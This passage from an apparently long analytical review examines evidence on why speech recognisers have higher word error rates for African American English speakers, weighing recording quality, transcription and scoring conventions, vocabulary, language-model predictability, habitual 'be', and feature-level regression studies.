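Equipment probably accounts for only part of the difference. Film-makers choose clear and fluent passages and cut the rest, while a linguist's interview keeps every restart and half-finished sentence. People may also speak more carefully to a camera crew. The team did not code the film's speakers for dialect density, and those speakers may have used fewer AAVE features than the people in the interviews. Li and colleagues say that future work should examine speaking style as well as recording quality.

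How researchers split the audio also affects the error rate. On the same Princeville interviews, Whisper's WER was 0.33 for whole recordings and 0.56 for single utterances. The whole recordings include the interviewer and give Whisper more surrounding speech. This difference of 0.23, with no change of equipment, is nearly as large as the film's advantage of 0.27. CORAAL's transcribers split the interviews at short pauses, so if the film's utterances were longer, some of its advantage would come from length.

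Two other differences could also have lowered the film's error rate. The film is not part of CORAAL, so it needed its own reference transcript, and a transcript that left out repeated words would lower the error rate. The film is also public on YouTube, and Whisper was trained on audio collected from the internet, so its training data could have included the film.

The perplexity figures are also evidence against a purely technical explanation. Princeville's transcripts were the hardest to predict for language models trained on any other set. The model trained on Valdosta, another rural southern community, predicted them best. Hiss on a recording doesn't change the speaker's wording, so Princeville's speech differs from the other communities' in ways that could cause errors on any equipment.

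A cleaner test would copy good digital interviews onto cassette and run the recogniser on both versions. The speakers, words and reference transcripts would be identical, so any extra errors would come from the tape.

### How much the cassettes could add to the gap

The 2020 study's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the cassettes contributed to the gap between Black and white speakers. Princeville supplied 21 of the 73 Black speakers, or 29%. If it supplied about the same share of their snippets, each reduction of 0.1 in Princeville's error rate would lower the average for all Black speakers by about 0.03. The table shows what would happen if better equipment had given Princeville the same error rate as one of the other two communities.

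| Princeville's WER with good equipment | Reduction from 0.38 | Fall in Black speakers' average WER | Share of the 0.16 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31, as in Washington | 0.07 | 0.02 | 13% |
| 0.20, as in Rochester | 0.18 | 0.05 | 32% |

The second row is a generous estimate that assumes good equipment would lower Princeville's error rate by the same proportion as the documentary did (0.38 × 0.29/0.56 = 0.20). Even then, two-thirds of the gap would remain. Washington's interviews had a median error rate 0.13 to 0.16 higher than the Californian sites', and all of them were digital.

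The cassettes matter more for explaining why some Black speakers are harder to transcribe than others. Princeville supplies most of the high-density speech in the 2020 study. If its error rate with good equipment were 0.20, the communities' error rates would no longer follow density. Washington would have the most errors, and Princeville would have the same rate as Rochester with four times the density. The rise in errors with dialect density across these three places therefore depends heavily on the assumption that Princeville's extra errors come from its speech rather than its recordings.

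### Recording quality in a modern dataset

More recent datasets can show whether the gap persists in speech that was never recorded on tape. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how the gap changes when engineers shrink Whisper to run on cheaper hardware. It also tests Li and colleagues' concern on Fair-Speech, a set of 26,471 short voice-assistant prompts from 593 speakers.

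The team estimated each recording's signal-to-noise ratio, which is how loud the speech is relative to the background. They fitted a straight line that predicted WER from this ratio, then tested whether speakers' ethnicity was still related to the errors that the line left unexplained. They found a relationship in all 34 combinations of model and numerical precision. After the adjustment, the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest grew by 15% on average, whereas it should have shrunk if noise had produced the gap. In the team's main comparison, Black speakers had the highest error rate and Asian speakers the lowest.

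The 34 results are not fully independent, because they come from related models running on the same recordings. As Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge, the signal-to-noise ratio also does not measure echo or distortion, which a distant microphone or an old cassette would likely introduce. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that background noise explains the gap in general, even if it explains part of it in CORAAL.

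Fairness tests that equalize recording quality can miss errors people get in ordinary use. Herron and colleagues recommend similar recording quality across groups, but they add that some groups encounter more noise in daily life, such as people of low socioeconomic status in Fair-Speech. If Black users more often had older phones or noisier homes, they would face a real accuracy gap that a test that recorded everyone in the same quiet room would miss.

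### Cleaning the text before scoring

Before counting errors, researchers normalise the reference transcript and the system's output so that trivial differences do not count as mistakes. Koenecke and colleagues put everything in lower case, removed punctuation and wrote numbers as words. They respelled "aks" as "ask", because no recogniser spells it the AAVE way, and changed "tryna" to "trying to" and "gonna" to "going to". They also removed swear words and fillers such as "um", since both recognisers and human transcribers treat these inconsistently.

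Other teams handle transcripts differently. Chang and colleagues kept swear words, fillers and restarts, and spelled reduced forms out in full because their recognisers were trained on audiobook transcripts that never use them. Li and colleagues turned number words into digits, the opposite of what Koenecke and colleagues did. Error rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same interviews.

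An invented example shows how much the rules matter. A speaker says "um dat dat man a pastor". Under CORAAL's conventions, the reference is "um that that man a pastor". System A outputs the words as pronounced, "um dat dat man a pastor", while System B outputs an edited version, "that man is a pastor".

| Scoring rule | WER of system A | WER of system B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference as transcribed | 2/6 = 0.33 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
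| Fillers removed | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Fillers and repeated words removed | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| The same, with "dat" accepted for "that" | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Fillers and repeated words removed, with "is" added to the reference | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0 |

Both systems captured the sentence's meaning, and either can score better depending on the scoring rule. System A can lose points for spelling a word as it was pronounced, and system B for adding a verb the speaker left out.

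Everyone says "um", repeats words and uses numbers, so scoring rules for these mostly raise or lower both groups' error rates together. Place names also affect both groups. The commercial systems misspelled "Tarboro" from the North Carolina interviews and "Yurok" and "Humboldt" from the Californian ones, and removing snippets containing such names did not meaningfully change the results. A neutral rule can still create a gap if different teams transcribed the two groups and only one team wrote down every "um". Koenecke and colleagues avoided this particular problem by deleting fillers from both sets.

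Rules about "dat" and missing verbs, by contrast, mostly affect AAVE speakers. The coded snippets from the 2020 study averaged 0.5 grammar features in 47 words. If a recogniser changed all of those features to mainstream grammar and each change counted as one error, WER would rise by about 0.01 (0.5/47), a small part of the 0.16 gap. The increase would be larger if changing a verb also led the system to get neighbouring words wrong.

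Pronunciation features could raise WER more, since there were 3.5 of them per snippet. A recogniser that spelled every one as it sounded would add about 0.07 to its WER (3.5/47), nearly half of the gap. Commercial systems usually produce standard spellings, so the risk is greater for recognisers without a separate language model. Chang and colleagues' four self-supervised models together wrote "is" for "it's" 461 times and "de" for "the" 46 times when transcribing Black speakers. Mojarad and Tang did not count such spellings, but noticed that wav2vec 2.0 often wrote "tes" or "dat" as the speaker had said it. Whisper and two recognisers with separate language models more often wrote the standard spelling or a different word. Mojarad and Tang warn that wav2vec 2.0 also sometimes wrote nothing or the wrong word, so not all of its errors on reduced clusters are faithful spellings.

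If faithful spelling were inflating the gap, scoring by letters should shrink it, because "an" for "and" is a whole wrong word but only one wrong letter out of three. Chang and colleagues also report a character error rate, which counts letters the way WER counts words. For wav2vec 2.0, the word error rate was 1.42 times as high for Black speakers as for white speakers, and the character error rate was 1.53 times as high. The ratio was larger for letters than for words in all five recognisers they tested. Unconventional spellings of correctly heard words therefore don't explain the whole gap in these models.

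### Six transcripts of the same interviews

Transcribers make many choices when they produce a reference transcript. Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, measured how much those choices matter for AAVE. Most of the team worked at Rev, a transcription company, and Tyler Kendall co-created CORAAL. They compared six transcripts of each of 27 CORAAL files, about ten hours of speech in total.

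People produced four of the transcripts. One was CORAAL's own, which linguistic researchers had checked in several stages. Two came from Rev's transcribers, and for one of these the team had labelled the speakers "Other African American", hoping to reach transcribers who knew the dialect. The fourth came from Amberscript, another transcription company. Rev's recogniser and Whisper large-v2 produced the two machine transcripts.

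The researchers scored the human transcripts against each other, treating one as a recogniser's output. WERs ranged from about 0.10 to 0.20. Rev's two versions were the most alike, and CORAAL's and Amberscript's differed most. Whisper's error rate of 0.14 on the Rochester interviews falls within this range of disagreement between professional transcribers, although the two studies cleaned their texts differently. At that level, a lower WER may only mean that a system's style is closer to the reference.

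Changing the reference transcripts changed the two recognisers' error rates by about 0.05. That is nearly a third of the gap that Koenecke and colleagues found, but transcription style would affect the gap only if the references for Black and white speakers followed different styles. Heuser and colleagues had no recordings of white speakers, so their result shows how much style could affect error rates but can't show how much it contributed to any difference between groups.

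The team then tried to explain the differences with three kinds of automatic tests. The first checked for verbatim choices, such as whether the transcriber kept fillers, restarts and repetitions. The second consisted of 17 tests for AAVE grammar, such as whether one transcript had changed a verb form to mainstream English. The third checked for contractions and reduced forms, such as "gonna" versus "going to". Verbatim choices accounted for the most differences, AAVE grammar for the second most, and reduced forms for very few.

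Whisper's transcripts differed most from the others in how verbatim they were, because Whisper tends to leave out fillers and repetitions. CORAAL's transcribers kept them, so leaving them out adds many errors to Whisper's count. Most of this penalty should apply to white speakers too, if their speech is also transcribed verbatim and they hesitate and repeat themselves as often as Black speakers do.

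The differences in grammar are more closely tied to AAVE, and they made up a relatively large share of the differences between CORAAL's transcripts and those from Rev's transcribers and recogniser. Heuser and colleagues suspect that Rev's transcribers tend to standardise grammar and that its recogniser learned to do the same from them. Rev's style guide tells transcribers to follow English grammar conventions "while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". A transcriber who regards "he a pastor" as a mistake could correct it under that instruction, while one who knows AAVE would keep it. Heuser and colleagues conclude that a single reference transcript may not be enough to judge a system.

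### Wrong words and lost meaning

Errors that only reflect transcription style should leave the meaning of a sentence mostly intact. Li and colleagues tested how often this happens by using a language model to convert each reference and each Whisper output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured the similarity of each pair of embeddings, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. They left out utterances with a WER above 1, where Whisper had usually added many words that nobody said.

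Among utterances with a WER above 0.3, the median similarity was 0.69, and 77% scored above 0.5, which Li and colleagues treat as moderate. Of 766 utterances with a WER above 0.8, 247 still scored above 0.5 and 53 scored above 0.8. They conclude that WER alone understates what recognisers can do, especially for uses such as voice assistants, where content matters more than exact wording.

In their example, a speaker says "on the on the rise" and the system writes "on the rise". They give the WER as 0.67, which is two errors divided by the three words of the output. The usual formula divides by the five words of the reference, which gives 0.40. Either way, the two dropped words count as errors, although the transcript keeps the meaning.

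The results also support WER. Across all utterances, WER and similarity had a rank correlation of −0.88, so transcripts with more wrong words usually lost more meaning. Two-thirds of the utterances with a WER above 0.8 did not reach even moderate similarity. An embedding can also miss small changes that matter. For example, "he been left" means that someone left long ago, but a model that learned from mainstream text may place it very close to "he has been left". Li and colleagues compared only Black speakers' utterances, so they could not test whether scoring meaning instead of words would narrow the gap with white speakers.

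### How well people transcribe AAVE

Human listeners help separate the effect of dialect from that of recording quality, because researchers can give them excellent audio. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested court reporters in Philadelphia, whose transcripts become the official record of what witnesses said. Certifying organisations require court reporters to be 95% or 98% accurate, but the tests rely mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges, according to Jones and Kalbfeld's online summary of the same title.

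The team tested 27 court reporters, about a third of the city's official pool. Nine native speakers of AAVE from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City each recorded 83 sentences. The sentences came from real speech and covered 13 grammatical features, such as "He been don't eat meat" and "It be that way sometimes". The reporters heard each sentence twice, followed by ten seconds of silence, and then had to transcribe and paraphrase it in "classroom English". The reporters said the audio was better than what they were used to in court.

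On average, the reporters got 82.9% of words right, and 59.5% of their sentences were fully correct. In 31% of sentences, their mistakes changed who did something, or what, when or where it happened. They paraphrased only about a third of the sentences correctly, though Jones and Kalbfeld say elsewhere in the same summary that 77% of paraphrases failed. One reporter turned "He a delivery man" into "he's Larry, man". In an example from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the stressed "been" that marks a distant past was mistaken for the name Ben.

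Good audio therefore did not prevent errors. But the 17% of words that the reporters got wrong can't be compared fairly with a recogniser's WER on interviews. The researchers chose the sentences for their AAVE grammar. "He don't eat meat" has one grammar feature in four words, a density of 0.25 without counting pronunciation, while the interview snippets in the 2020 study average 0.11. The reporters also heard single sentences without conversational context. And the study had no speakers of Mainstream American English, so it can't show how many errors the reporters would have made on isolated sentences regardless of dialect.

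Black court reporters did not transcribe significantly more accurately than white ones. The Inquirer reported that they made up about 26% of the sample, paraphrased better and made fewer syntax mistakes. Jones and Kalbfeld instead describe weak evidence that Black reporters understood the accents better but still struggled to transcribe the grammar. Neither pattern is well established, because the sample included only about seven Black reporters.

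A newer study, *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English* (Walker, 2026), includes the missing comparison group. It compared private human and AI transcription services on Black English and Standard American English. Both the people and the AI made more mistakes on Black English, and the mistakes often changed or hid meaning in ways that would matter in court. A gap between dialects can therefore arise among human listeners, without an acoustic model or a scoring rule causing it.

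Human mistakes can also distort the measured gap, because a person writes the reference transcript. If a transcriber mishears an AAVE speaker and the recogniser gets the word right, the recogniser is still marked wrong. Transcribers who make more mistakes on Black speakers' recordings would then make the gap look larger than it is. Shared mistakes can also make the gap look smaller, because no error is counted when the transcriber and the recogniser both write "he's a pastor" for "he a pastor". CORAAL's references are less prone to either problem than most, because several people familiar with AAVE checked each file with the whole recording available. A company that tests its recogniser against transcripts from an ordinary service doesn't have those checks.

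## Whether the errors come from pronunciation or from vocabulary and grammar

The Philadelphia court reporters struggled with sentences that researchers had chosen for their AAVE grammar. Speech recognisers might fail for the same reason, or because of how AAVE speakers sound. Koenecke and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the speakers' sound was the main cause. They first tried to rule out vocabulary and grammar, then compared error rates for Black and white speakers saying the same words.

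### Vocabulary

Many recognisers choose from a fixed list of words, so they always get a word wrong if it isn't on the list. If Black speakers used more of the missing words, that alone could produce a gap. The researchers approximated each commercial system's list by collecting every distinct word in its transcripts of both groups. Google's estimated list had 8,852 words.

They then found that 98 to 99% of the words each group spoke, counting repeats, appeared on each of the five systems' lists. Google's list lacked 1,344 of the words that Black speakers said and 1,393 of those that white speakers said. Even if Google got every missing word wrong, those words would add only about 0.013 to Black speakers' WER and 0.014 to white speakers'.

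The real word lists were probably longer than the rebuilt ones, so missing words are an unlikely explanation. But a rebuilt list includes any word the system produced even once, for any speaker, so the system may still have missed a listed word every other time. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) reports that one recogniser missed 1.5% of common words in audiobook recordings and 32.9% of very rare ones. In more than half of these misses, another recogniser got the word right from the same recording. Recognisers could also often miss words such as "finna", which are common in AAVE conversation but rare in training data.

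The vocabulary test also can't detect problems with grammar. "Be", "done" and "been" are in any recogniser's vocabulary, but AAVE uses all three in ways that Mainstream American English does not.

### Predicting the next word

Koenecke and colleagues tested grammar with perplexity. For a transcript of N words, x₁ to x_N, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/(N − 1)) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where the sum runs from the second word to the last. A perplexity of 45 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick from 45 equally likely words. The commercial systems' language models were not available, so the researchers used three public ones.

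| Language model | Black speakers | White speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 115 | 153 | 0.75 |
| GPT | 52 | 68 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2 | 45 | 55 | 0.82 |

All three models predicted Black speakers' words better than white speakers'. If unfamiliar grammar caused the accuracy gap, one would expect the opposite.

For individual AAVE phrases, however, GPT-2's perplexity was higher when "is" or "are" was left out. It was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor", and 570 for "where they from" compared with 20 for "where are they from". The difference was small for "we able to fight for the cause", which scored 54, compared with 51 for the version with "we're".

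The researchers attribute the lower average perplexity for Black speakers at least partly to repetition. Black speakers in the sample used 5,651 different words and white speakers used 6,280. The researchers also calculated perplexity with a model based only on how often each word occurs in each group's speech. It was 386 for Black speakers and 452 for white speakers, a ratio of 0.85. GPT-2's ratio was similar, at 0.82, so repetition could account for most of its result. In that case, the result would be weak evidence of how well GPT-2 handles AAVE grammar.

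An average over a whole transcript is also a weak test of grammar. The coded snippets had only one grammar feature in every 94 words, so a few badly predicted phrases hardly affect the average, though each can still cause an error. A recognizer uses its language model to choose between transcripts that fit the same audio, so an error depends on whether the model favors "he's a pastor" over "he a pastor", not on how predictable a group's conversation is overall. GPT-2 favored the mainstream version of all five phrases that the researchers list.

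The public models were also only stand-ins for the commercial ones. Koenecke and colleagues thought the commercial models probably had similar statistical properties, but one trained on voice searches, for example, might have ranked the two groups differently.

### Identical phrases

To remove differences in wording, the last test used 206 phrases of five to eight words that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said, such as "and my mother was a". The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published error rates.

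| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 | 2.3 | 0.16 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 0.11 |
| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.10 |

Every system made more errors on Black speakers' versions of the phrases, and all but Google's made about twice as many. Because the words were identical, the researchers attributed the difference to pronunciation and prosody (rhythm, pitch, stress and vowel length). Dialect density largely leaves out prosody, so differences in sound could explain the gap even if the number of AAVE features does not.

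However, matching the words does not control for differences in microphone, room or region, so the test cannot separate the effects of pronunciation from those of recording conditions.

Phrases like "and then a lot of the" also come from longer sentences. If the systems transcribed the whole snippet, AAVE grammar just before or after a phrase could have led to errors inside it.

The abstract of the 2020 study describes the gap on these phrases as equally large, which is true of the ratio of Black to white speakers' error rates (1.8 in the full sample). But the difference in WER was 0.16 in the full sample and 0.10 on the phrases. If that drop is taken at face value, wording and grammar explain 0.06, or nearly two-fifths of the gap. The phrases were also easier, though, since white speakers' error rate on them was about half its level in the full sample. If easier speech reduces both groups'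 error rates in proportion, the ratio is the fairer comparison, and the smaller difference is not evidence of a grammar problem.

### Habitual "be"

The most direct evidence that grammar causes errors comes from *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Martin and Tang, 2020), which compared habitual "be", as in "I be in my office by 7:30", with ordinary uninflected "be", as in "He wanted to be a lawyer". The two sound the same, so a system that recognizes one less accurately than the other is probably failing on the grammar.

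Martin and Tang labelled every "be" in the CORAAL transcripts by hand as habitual or ordinary. After excluding those spoken by interviewers who were not Black, they had 376 habitual and 2,974 ordinary examples. They ran Google's commercial recogniser and the open-source DeepSpeech first on the utterance containing each "be" and then on the speaker's whole turn.

A "be" counted as correct only if the transcript contained it in the same grammatical role. The researchers checked this with software that analyses sentence structure, then by comparing neighbouring words, and finally by hand. If a system transcribed the habitual example as "I'll be in my office by 7:30", the "be" counted as wrong because the sentence now described a plan instead of a habit.

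| System | Audio | Ordinary "be" correct | Habitual "be" correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Single utterance | 72% | 33% |
| Google | Whole turn | 77% | 29% |
| DeepSpeech | Single utterance | 39% | 8% |
| DeepSpeech | Whole turn | 49% | 15% |

When Google's system had more context, its accuracy rose for ordinary "be" and fell for habitual "be". This would be expected if the extra context strengthened a preference for mainstream sentences. DeepSpeech improved on both, so the pattern does not hold for every system.

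The researchers then used regression models that allowed each speaker a different baseline and controlled for the amount of context, errors in the surrounding words, speaking rate and noise. Both systems remained significantly less likely to transcribe habitual "be" correctly, at both lengths of audio. Noise had no significant effect on the accuracy of "be". Faster speech significantly lowered that accuracy only for DeepSpeech on single utterances, although it was associated with more errors in the surrounding words in all cases.

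Words near a habitual "be" also had higher error rates. When Google's system transcribed single utterances, the WER for the words before "be" was 0.55 when it was habitual and 0.37 when it was ordinary. For the words after "be", the WER was 0.48 and 0.35, respectively. Martin and Tang suggest a "domino effect", in which one wrong word makes other wrong words more likely. In their example, a system that mistakes "melting" for "cooking" may then write "rice" for "ice".

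These extra errors were less consistent after the researchers added controls. Only the words after a habitual "be" had significantly more errors with DeepSpeech, while only the words before it did with Google, and only on single utterances. But one of the controls was whether the system transcribed "be" itself correctly. If a wrong "be" causes errors nearby, this control removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

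### How much grammar could add to the gap

Habitual "be" is too rare to explain much of the gap between Black and white speakers. Martin and Tang found 376 examples in about 105 hours of audio. Those hours would contain about a million words at the rate of CORAAL's 1960s Washington interviews, which have 333,500 words in 34 hours. If each habitual "be" caused five extra errors, WER would rise by about 0.002, compared with a gap of 0.16.

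Other grammar features are more common, and Mojarad and Tang found that a missing "is" or "are" also goes with more errors across the whole utterance. Google's results for habitual "be" allow a rough estimate of how many errors grammar features could add in total. In a ten-word utterance, lower accuracy on "be" itself adds about 0.4 errors and the higher error rate on the other nine words adds about 1.4, for a total of 1.8. If every grammar feature had the same effect, the coded snippets' rate of one feature in 94 words would raise WER by 0.02, or about an eighth of the gap.

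This is probably an overestimate for most features. A missing plural "-s" is unlikely to disrupt a sentence as much as a habitual "be", and utterances with habitual "be" may also contain more AAVE pronunciations. But grammar could matter more for particular speakers. The Lower East Side speakers averaged 0.025 grammar features per word, which would add 0.045 to their error rate if each feature added the same number of errors.

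### AAVE in the training data

Recognisers have had few examples of these patterns to learn from. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2022 study by Martin, who found that uninflected "be", completive "done" and "ain't" are rare in four collections that engineers commonly use to train or test recognisers. Fisher and Switchboard consist of telephone conversations, LibriSpeech of audiobooks and TIMIT of read sentences. DeepSpeech was trained on three of the four, and it got only 8% of habitual "be"s right on single utterances.

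AAVE is also scarce in text collections. Mojarad and Tang cite work by Deas and colleagues, which found that AAVE made up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in open collections for training language models. Common quality filters removed AAVE more often than mainstream text.

Martin and Wright (2023), in *Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue that research on the accuracy gap has paid too little attention to what linguists know about AAVE. Counting AAVE grammar features in training data is one way to use that knowledge, but it can't show whether grammar or pronunciation causes more errors. Speech collections with little AAVE grammar probably have few AAVE pronunciations too, so we would expect a shortage of AAVE data to cause both kinds of error.

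### How much recognisers rely on predictable wording

If grammar and vocabulary were the main problem, a recogniser's knowledge of likely word sequences should help it less on AAVE than on the speech it learned from. Robertson, Penn and Dunbar (2024), in *Quantifying the Role of Textual Predictability in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested this with a method from research on human hearing. In 1988, Boothroyd and Nittrouer had people listen through noise to random words and to sentences of varying predictability. They found that the error rates were related by

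e_context = e_isolated^k,

where e_isolated is the error rate on random words and e_context the rate on sentences. If k is 1, predictable wording does not help. If k is 1.6, an error rate of 0.50 on unpredictable speech falls to 0.33 on predictable speech.

Robertson and colleagues compared audiobook recordings with interviews from Rochester and Princeville. They sorted the utterances into three groups by how well a language model trained on audiobook text predicted them. They then added white noise at many levels, ran five recognisers and estimated k from the error rates on the most and least predictable groups. If a recogniser's predictions of likely wording did not fit AAVE, its k should be closer to 1 on the interviews than on the audiobooks.

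Across the five recognisers, k was 1.53 for the Rochester interviews and 1.67 for the Princeville interviews, compared with 1.40 for clean audiobook recordings. Robertson and colleagues conclude that the recognisers' difficulties with AAVE come mostly from failures to model its sounds. They acknowledge that the interview figures are probably too high, because k tends to rise with the error rate. But when they compared estimates at similar error rates, those for the interviews still routinely matched or exceeded those for audiobooks.

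The five models' error rates are easier to interpret without added noise. The table gives the noise-free rates for the large version of wav2vec 2.0, the most accurate of the five.

| Speech | Most predictable | Middle | Least predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| Rochester | 0.146 | 0.208 | 0.260 |
| Princeville | 0.378 | 0.470 | 0.543 |

Even the most predictable Princeville utterances had a higher error rate than the least predictable Rochester ones. Princeville's wording was no harder to predict by this measure, since 24% of its utterances fell in the most predictable group, compared with 18% of Rochester's and 37% of those from clean audiobooks.

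These figures also allow an estimate of how much the interviews' less predictable wording raised the error rate. If the interviews had the same mix of predictable and unpredictable utterances as the audiobooks, and the error rate within each group stayed the same, the overall error rate would fall from about 0.21 to 0.19 in Rochester and from about 0.46 to 0.44 in Princeville. The drop of about 0.02 in each place is close to the estimate for grammar from Google's results. The calculation weights by utterances, not words, and leaves out the most extreme utterances.

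The table also helps to interpret the 206 identical phrases. The WER gap between Princeville and Rochester is 0.28 on the least predictable speech and 0.23 on the most predictable. Gaps between groups can therefore shrink on predictable wording even when the cause is in the audio, so some of the drop from 0.16 to 0.10 in the 2020 study can be explained without grammar.

Like the comparison of identical phrases, Robertson and colleagues' study can't separate pronunciation from recording quality and speaking style. It compares interviews with audiobooks, and Princeville's interviews were recorded on cassette, so tape hiss and casual speech count as failures to model the sound. It also averages predictability over whole utterances, which might miss a problem confined to a few constructions such as habitual "be". Its result conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that Princeville's transcripts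 were the hardest to predict for models trained on other CORAAL communities. The two studies measure different things, and the measure based on audiobooks is closer to what wav2vec 2.0 learned from.

### Systems that learn sound and wording together

The 2020 argument assumes an acoustic model and a language model that can fail separately. Single-network systems such as Whisper instead estimate one quantity, which appears in *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) as

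P(Yₜ | Y₀, …, Yₜ₋₁; X),

the probability of the next piece of text Yₜ given the text so far and the audio X. That number contains no separate score for the sound or for the preceding words.

A recogniser can predict words even without a separate language model. Robertson and colleagues ran wav2vec 2.0 without one, yet on clean audiobooks its large version had a k of 1.57, higher than the 1.31 to 1.42 of the three recognisers with explicit language models. It had evidently learned from its training audio which words tend to occur together. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2026) found biases towards certain meanings deep within the part of recognisers that represents sound. An error that starts in the "acoustic" part may therefore still result from the wording.

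Pronunciation and grammar can also combine to cause a single error. Mojarad and Tang describe how a system may transcribe "be comin'" as "became". This error requires both the habitual "be" and the "-in'" ending, so attributing it to pronunciation or grammar alone would be arbitrary.

Context can help a recogniser with unfamiliar pronunciation but also make it more likely to over-correct unfamiliar grammar. On *CARB* (2026), a test set of answers from native and non-native English speakers, adding context generally lowered error rates, most of all on one-word answers and on medium or heavy accents. It also made every recogniser more prone to over-correct what the speaker had said. The test set does not cover AAVE specifically.

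A language model trained on AAVE should avoid some of that harm. Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, ran wav2vec 2.0 on the 1960s Washington interviews with and without a language model trained on CORAAL's Washington transcripts. They looked at words in which speakers often drop a final consonant or say "-in'" for "-ing". With the language model, wrong transcriptions of these words fell by about a third, from 12,734 to 8,283, and cases where the system wrote a word only one sound away from the one spoken fell from 1,006 to 277.

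Better word prediction can therefore repair many errors, whatever caused them. Even with the language model, though, speakers who used the reduced form had slightly higher error rates than speakers who used the full one, so pronunciation still had an effect. The improvement of a third is probably overstated, because the language model's training text included the correct transcripts of the interviews used in the test.

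## The view that particular features matter more than their number

Dialect density counts the dropped "t" in "tes" the same as the missing verb in "he a pastor". That is a reasonable way to measure how much AAVE a person speaks, but it explains errors only if each feature affects recognition about equally. Mojarad and Tang argue that the effects differ greatly, so a count can hide which features cause the errors.

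Research on German gives some reason to expect that some dialect features cause more recognition errors than others. In *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025), Whisper large-v3 correctly transcribed 75% of the words whose pronunciation or form differed from Standard German, but made errors on 63% of the words from dialect vocabulary.

### Two features and five recognisers

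Mojarad and Tang's 2026 study compares one sound feature, consonant cluster reduction, with one grammar feature, the null copula. The sample was 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from all eight CORAAL sets. An utterance here is a stretch of speech between two pauses, so it may be only part of a sentence. Each one contained a word ending in a two-consonant cluster, a place where "is" or "are" could appear, or both.

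| Utterances containing | Number | Speakers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cluster only | 4,891 | 173 | Reduced or full cluster |
| A place for "is" or "are" only | 2,706 | 195 | Verb missing or present |
| Both | 2,439 | 196 | All four combinations |

CORAAL's transcripts don't add verbs that speakers omitted, so people could label the null copulas from the text. For five of the eight sets, a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples found the candidates, and the researchers checked them.

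The transcripts don't show dropped consonants, so the researchers used a forced aligner, which matches a transcript to its audio sound by sound. They added a shortened pronunciation of each cluster word to the aligner's dictionary, such as "tes" beside "test". The aligner then chose the version that fitted the recording better.

The researchers ran five recognisers without further training. Two were Kaldi systems, which have separate acoustic and language models and differ mainly in their training data (250 and 2,500 hours). Two were wav2vec 2.0 models of different sizes, both trained on the same 960 hours of audiobooks and run without a language model. The fifth was the smallest English-only version of Whisper. Each system transcribed at least 30 seconds of speech around the target utterance.

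### Separating a feature from the people who use it

Speakers who often leave out "is" may also be harder to transcribe for other reasons. In an invented example, Ann says "is" in nine utterances, with an average WER of 0.20, and leaves it out in one, with a WER of 0.30. Ben says it in one utterance, with a WER of 0.50, and leaves it out in nine, with an average of 0.60. Across both speakers, the average WER is 0.23 with "is" and 0.57 without it, a difference of 0.34, but for each speaker the difference is 0.10. The rest arises because Ben, who is harder to transcribe either way, supplied most of the utterances without "is."

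Mixed-effects regression reduces this problem by estimating a separate baseline for each speaker:

WER = general baseline + speaker's adjustment + effect of the feature + effects of age and gender + leftover error.

The feature's effect is a "fixed effect", the average difference the researchers want to estimate. The speakers' adjustments are "random effects", which the model treats as draws from a population of speakers. The tutorial *Linear models and linear mixed effects models in R with linguistic applications* (2013) explains that random effects give structure to variation that an ordinary regression treats as one error term. Some of Mojarad and Tang's models also gave each word its own baseline, since some words are harder to recognise than others however people pronounce them.

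In *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021) recommend a similar method for comparing groups of speakers. They warn that researchers can draw wrong conclusions if they ignore unmeasured differences between individuals.

Speaker baselines help most when the same person produces utterances both with and without "is". They don't fully remove the effect of the recording if most utterances with "is" come from one set of interviews and most without it come from another.

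### The damage from each feature

The table gives the results for each feature separately. The cluster column compares whole utterances with and without a reduced cluster, controlling for the number of cluster words in each.

| System | Overall WER | Odds ratio for the cluster word | Extra WER with a reduced cluster | Extra WER with a null copula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 250 hours | 0.564 | 2.14 | 0.008 | 0.097 |
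| Kaldi, 2,500 hours | 0.553 | 2.16 | 0.003 | 0.136 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 0.479 | 1.93 | 0.017 | 0.111 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 0.421 | 1.56 | 0.029 | 0.130 |
| Whisper tiny | 0.285 | 1.23 | 0.005 | 0.117 |

The null copula was associated with a statistically significant increase in WER in every system, ranging from 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points. The increase for cluster reduction was significant only in the larger wav2vec 2.0 model.

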